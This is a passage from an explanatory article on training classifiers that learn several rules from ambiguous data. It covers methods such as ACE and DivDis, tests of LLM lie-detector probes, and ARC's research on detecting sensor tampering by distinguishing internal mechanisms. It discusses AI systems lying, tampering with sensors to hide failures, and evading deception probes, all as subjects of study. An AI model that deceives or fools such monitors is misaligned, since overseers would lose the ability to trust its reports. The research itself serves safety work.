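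Their own method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), needs only a lower bound on the mix rate. It picks the k unlabelled photographs that the heads are most likely to split as "mug" and "pan", and the k that they are most likely to split the other way. It then trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those and leaves the rest alone. With two heads, the extra loss is

average over the first k of [−ln p₁(mug) − ln p₂(pan)] + average over the other k of [−ln p₁(pan) − ln p₂(mug)]

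where p₁ and p₂ are the heads' probabilities, and a tunable weight multiplies each average. If head 1 gives a photograph a 70% probability of "mug" and head 2 a 60% probability of "pan", the chance of that split is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. If this is among the k highest, the photograph contributes 0.36 + 0.51 = 0.87 before averaging, and training pushes both probabilities towards 100%. The method thus enlarges small differences that the heads already have.

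For the shop's 1,000 photographs, a lower bound of 4% gives k = 20. There are 25 real conflicts of each kind, so the correct pair of rules can reach a loss of zero. A bound of 10% gives k = 50, which forces the heads to disagree on at least 25 ordinary photographs of each kind. A bound that is too low avoids this problem but gives the heads less to learn from.

Daniels and colleagues tested this on six image and text data sets with complete correlation in training and mix rates from 10% to 100% in the unlabelled data. ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%. With a bound of 50%, it did best at rates of 50% and above, and badly at lower rates. DivDis peaked at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, as the proofs suggest. The researchers used labelled test data to decide which head to score on which property, so the benchmark measures whether both rules were learned but doesn't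 test the choice between them.

They also ran the methods on ordinary Waterbirds, whose training set has a few conflict examples. The table gives average accuracy on the bird, average accuracy on the background (from the other head) and worst-group accuracy on the bird.

| Method | Bird | Background | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
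| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE's lead over DivDis on the worst group is small compared with DivDis's variation between runs (8.1 points). The difference is clearer on the background, where ACE with the higher bound separated the two properties much better. The choice of bound matters more than the choice between ACE and DivDis, but a developer rarely knows the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably raise the loss on held-out data. They set the threshold for "noticeably" knowing the true rates, so the threshold needs testing on new data.

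Researchers also disagree about tuning. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out labelled data was a good guide for choosing DivDis's settings on ordinary Waterbirds. Daniels and colleagues object that under complete correlation, a classifier that learned only the background would also score perfectly on such data. In their experiments, the loss on held-out labelled data was uncorrelated with DivDis's final performance, whereas ACE's total loss, which includes the loss on unlabelled data, predicted ACE's performance almost perfectly.

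### An experiment with tampered measurements

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to language models that predict measurements, such as whether several sensors will report that a diamond is still in its vault. In the trusted training data, the sensors are always accurate, so "safe" and "reported safe" are the same label. In the untrusted data, someone may have tampered with the sensors to hide a theft.

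In this task, nobody tampers when the diamond really is safe, so whenever the heads disagree, the intended head must be the one that answers "not safe", and no person needs to choose it. The researchers could therefore train the heads to disagree only in that direction.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random real success above a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the vault task, ACE came within 0.01 of the best method, which scored 0.985. On a second task, based on generated stories, the best method scored 0.961. ACE scored lower, but clearly higher than DivDis and two simpler baselines. The best method learns from cases where the measurements contradict each other, which happens when tampering only partly succeeds. ACE doesn't need such cases, so it might still work against an agent skilled enough to tamper without causing contradictions. The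 two language models had 350 million and 1 billion parameters, far fewer than current systems.

### Faces with captions and a misplaced coin

Some of ACE's developers had earlier built a benchmark for this problem, called HappyFaces. Each image shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word HAPPY and every other face has the word SAD. In some unlabelled images, the word and the expression conflict. A program must return two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, and gets a score for both. On a balanced test set, a program that learned only the word would get every word and half the expressions right, for an average of 75%. Only scores above that count as progress. DivDis again worked best when the word and the expression conflicted in about half the unlabelled images.

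Either classifier can be the right one to keep, depending on whether the developer wants to recognise emotions from expressions or read captions.

An agent's goal can be ambiguous in the same way. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the coin is always at the right end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn identical rewards. An early version of ACE explored levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward, and produced two candidate reward functions. It could then pursue both goals at once, or show a person two scenes, each rated highly by a different function, and ask which was right.

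To measure the benefit, the developers compared each agent with a simple program that always moved or jumped to the right. The ordinary agent reached the coin only slightly more often than this program. An agent that pursued both goals had twice that lead, and an agent that received a single answer from a person had more than four times that lead. Because the ordinary agent's lead was so small, the success rates of the other two may still have been modest. The result mainly shows that one answer can redirect an agent once it has both candidate goals.

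### If the unlabelled data contain no conflicts

All these methods need unlabelled inputs that separate the two readings. The shop that threw out its conflict examples can easily get more, because about one in twenty of its new photographs will show one. If a shop instead photographed 950 objects and never saw a metal mug or a ceramic pan, it can be 95% confident that conflict examples make up less than about 0.3% of what its source produces. Another 10,000 photographs would then contain at most about 30, and possibly none.

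If the unlabelled photographs contain no conflicts between the two cues, the two correct rules never disagree on them. DivDis and ACE would still train the heads to disagree, so the heads would have to differ in some other way. Photographs from another source may contain conflicts, but they also differ from the labelled ones in other ways. If a second shop has bluer lighting, one head could learn to answer by shape under yellow light and reverse its answer under blue light, and still fit all the labelled photographs. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest penalising differences between how the network represents the two sources.

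For mugs and pans, it is simpler to photograph 50 metal mugs, label them and use the repairs for incomplete correlation. Learning several rules is more useful when nobody knows what the second cue is, since the heads' disagreements may reveal it. Two heads may not be enough, however, because F cues that all fit the labels can disagree in 2^F − 2 ways, which is 2 for two cues but 30 for five.

### Which reading wins by default

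Developers often train on completely correlated data without knowing it, and the outcome then depends on which property the model tends to rely on. In 2026, researchers measured this tendency for 37 properties of text, including language, tone, the presence of code, lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim instead of correcting it).

For each pair of properties, the researchers built four groups of passages, like the shop's four groups of objects. They could build all four for 663 of the 666 possible pairs. They might train a classifier to separate Spanish code from English prose, then test it on Spanish prose and English code. They trained on each pair twice, reversing the correlation the second time (here, English code against Spanish prose), which gave 1,326 contests. One language model wrote most of the passages, and a second checked that each had the intended properties.

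They tried three kinds of classifier built from the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. The first was the model itself, with all its weights adjusted by further training (fine-tuning). The other two were linear probes on the unchanged model. One read the average of its activations over the passage, and the other read the activations at the point where the model was about to answer.

The results fit a formula like the one for ranking chess players:

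average log-odds in favour of A over B on the conflict passages ≈ strength of A − strength of B

The researchers estimated one number for each property, its strength, from its contests against the others. When they left a pair out of the estimation, the strengths predicted its winner 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probing. When property A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 98.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 99.7% for probing.

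Properties that affect the whole text, such as its language or spelling with digits in place of letters, were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one example, the training data paired lies with an emotional tone and truth with a flat one. The classifier then assigned a flat passage to the flat, truthful class with odds of about 270 to 1, even though every sentence in the passage was false.

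For probes, there is a simple explanation. Let **a** be the average change in the model's activations when property A switches on, and **b** the change for B. The training classes differ by **a** + **b**, so a simple probe scores inputs along that direction. A conflict example with A but not B lies at (**a** − **b**)/2 from the midpoint, and its score is

(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**)/2 = (|**a**|² − |**b**|²)/2

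The probe therefore relies on whichever property changes the activations more. If material is +3 or −3 and shape is +1 or −1, as in the two-number autoencoder, **a** has length 6 and **b** has length 2. A ceramic pan scores (36 − 4)/2 = 16 in favour of "mug". Fine-tuning didn't follow this rule as closely, and could learn to rely on a single planted word that hardly changed the average activations.

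The researchers then tried to make the weaker property win. Describing the wanted property in the prompt usually moved fine-tuned classifiers towards it but hardly moved probes on the passage, because the instruction changed the model's answer but barely changed its representation of the text. Exaggerating the weaker property, for instance by making every sentence a blatant lie, shifted the log-odds by an average of 3.7 units for fine-tuned classifiers and 0.22 for probes. Clear contests had margins of 5 to 20 units or more, so only one of 663 probe contests changed its winner.

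Adding one of the two missing groups, correctly labelled, was more effective. In the shop example, this would mean adding metal mugs but no ceramic pans. It led to correct answers on the group still missing in 69% of cases, but failed systematically when the difference in strength exceeded about 12.7 units. Most of those failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. When the researchers added conflict examples one by one, the effect depended on the number of examples rather than their share of the data.

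The ranking for probes was almost the same in four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. For fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.92. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety-related properties became stronger for fine-tuning, especially harmfulness, and describing the wanted property helped even with lying. But with six correlated properties instead of two, the probe and fine-tuning rankings only partly agreed. Reversing a correlation also sometimes changed which property won. For example, mood beat confidence of tone when they were paired one way but lost to it when the pairing was reversed.

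People designed the experiments and wrote the account, but an automated system and a coding assistant did most of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and put the chance that the overall story is correct at around 80%. They worry most about how they generated the passages. The formula for probes makes the probe result more credible, because it explains that result without relying on any particular set of passages.

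### Detectors of deception

A developer who wants to catch a language model lying may train a probe on examples of honest and dishonest answers. To collect the dishonest ones, the developer often has to tell the model to lie. Every dishonest example then also contains an instruction to lie, which is a stronger cue than the lying itself. The probe can score well on similar test examples but miss lies the model tells without being instructed to.

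von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined eight probes from earlier work, an adapted version of one of them, and a new probe of their own. They collected 8,916 answers from three language models. Each model answered factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers had to decide what should count as a lie when a model plays a character. They chose any statement that contradicts what the same model says as a normal assistant, because a false answer can harm users whatever role produced it.

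In the basic test, true answers follow the assistant's prompt and false ones follow a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In a stricter test, both answers follow the character's prompt. In another test, truth conflicts with compliance. The model is told to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, and the probe compares a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROC for six of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rate false answers as more truthful.

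| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers given on instruction, followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Characters with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
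| True and false statements of simple facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, with more facts and instructions to answer wrongly (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe in the first row was trained on the same true statements in both classes, so only the instruction distinguished them. It could not have learned anything about false statements from those labels, and it did worse than chance once the prompts matched. The probe in the fourth row avoided this problem because its honest and dishonest training answers followed the same prompt. But the honest answers in its training data also agreed with the prompt, and the probe failed the compliance test almost completely.

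The new probe's training data include questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. Answering these truthfully means disobeying the instruction, so they are conflict examples. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that the probe's perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to separate truth from compliance. Its result on the characters is better evidence, because the training data contained none. Together with the contests between properties, this suggests that information about truth is available to a linear probe, but that the probe relies on a stronger trait when that trait predicts the same labels.

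Other traits probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the compliance test and two similar ones almost perfectly, yet scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt. None of the tested traits could explain this. The experiments also cover only single answers and models of up to 70 billion parameters.

Writing style is another such trait. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean tests became fragile when the data shifted. Training on more varied styles restored the AUROC to about 0.98 on styles absent from the training data, in both the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. The fragility therefore came from the narrow training data, not from linear probes themselves.

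A probe that fails can also mislead people about the model. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer that the game requires are always the same. A "truth probe" and a "required-answer probe" trained on those conversations therefore have identical labels and are the same probe. With a rival, the two labels are opposites, so

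AUROC for truth + AUROC for the required answer = 1

In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival, the probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for truth. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still contained the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may have helped. The secret bit also appeared in the prompt, so the probe may only have read a stored copy of it.

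In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes on an instructed Llama-3.1-8B model. Both scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, but when rivals replaced the allies in the same conversations, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The probes follow different rules that agree on all the compliant data, as the material rule and a perfect shape rule do. Testing a deception detector only on honest behaviour can't show which rule it follows.

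A developer should therefore vary the instruction, the style and the role separately from honesty, and include both true answers that disobey and lies that comply. Some combinations may be impossible to collect, such as verifiable lies that a model tells for its own reasons. Fine-tuning a classifier with a description of what counts as a lie may then work better than a probe, at least for larger models. The evidence for this comes from experiments that set one property against another, about which their own authors have doubts, and the approach still needs to be tested on lies that nobody requested.

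### Telling mechanisms apart without labels

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies theoretical problems in AI alignment, has considered whether repair is possible without conflict examples. In its example, an AI system predicts what sensors will show after an action and picks actions with good predicted readings. The readings can look good because things went well or because someone tampered with the sensors. ARC hopes to tell these cases apart by the different mechanisms inside the predictor that produce the same output.

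In the shop example, suppose a classifier answers "mug" for ceramic mugs because of both their material and their handles. If it answers "mug" for a ceramic pan because of the material alone, a monitor could flag the unusual reason without any label. But if the classifier uses only material for both objects, the same mechanism produces both answers and the monitor has no difference to detect.

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines the conjecture that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart at reasonable computational cost. The hardest case it offers comes from number theory. Fermat's test checks whether a number n might be prime by picking a random number a and testing whether

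aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n

Every prime passes the test. Most other numbers fail for some a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because it has no repeated prime factor and because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, all divide 560. A prime such as 13 passes for a simpler reason, since its only prime factor is itself and 12 divides 12.

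If someone uses the test to search for a prime with an extra property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a system that searches for actions with good predicted readings may find tampering if tampering is easier than doing the job.

Better tests can tell the two cases apart. One checks for extra square roots of 1. If n is prime, only numbers that leave a remainder of 1 or −1 when divided by n have squares that leave a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. So 67 is an extra square root of 1, and 561 isn't prime. The example therefore doesn't refute the conjecture. But mathematicians knew Fermat's test long before they found a quick, reliable one, and a training procedure might likewise learn the weaker test and have no way to reach a stronger one.

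A clear counterexample to the conjecture would be a function with two plainly different mechanisms for the same output and no known efficient way to tell which one was responsible for a given input. ARC knew of none, but this is only weak support, because the conjecture covers every possible computation and "distinct mechanisms" has no precise definition yet. An automatic method that turned Fermat's test into one that excludes Carmichael numbers would be much better evidence. The essay's author guessed there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

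If the conjecture is false, rewarding honest answers would not work, because training can't find a distinction that no efficient program can compute. Inspecting the model's internal features would fail for the same reason. ARC suggests making the sensors so hard to deceive that tampering takes more effort than the intended task. Another option is to make the sensors hard to deceive by accident, and then look for signs that the system is deliberately trying to deceive them.
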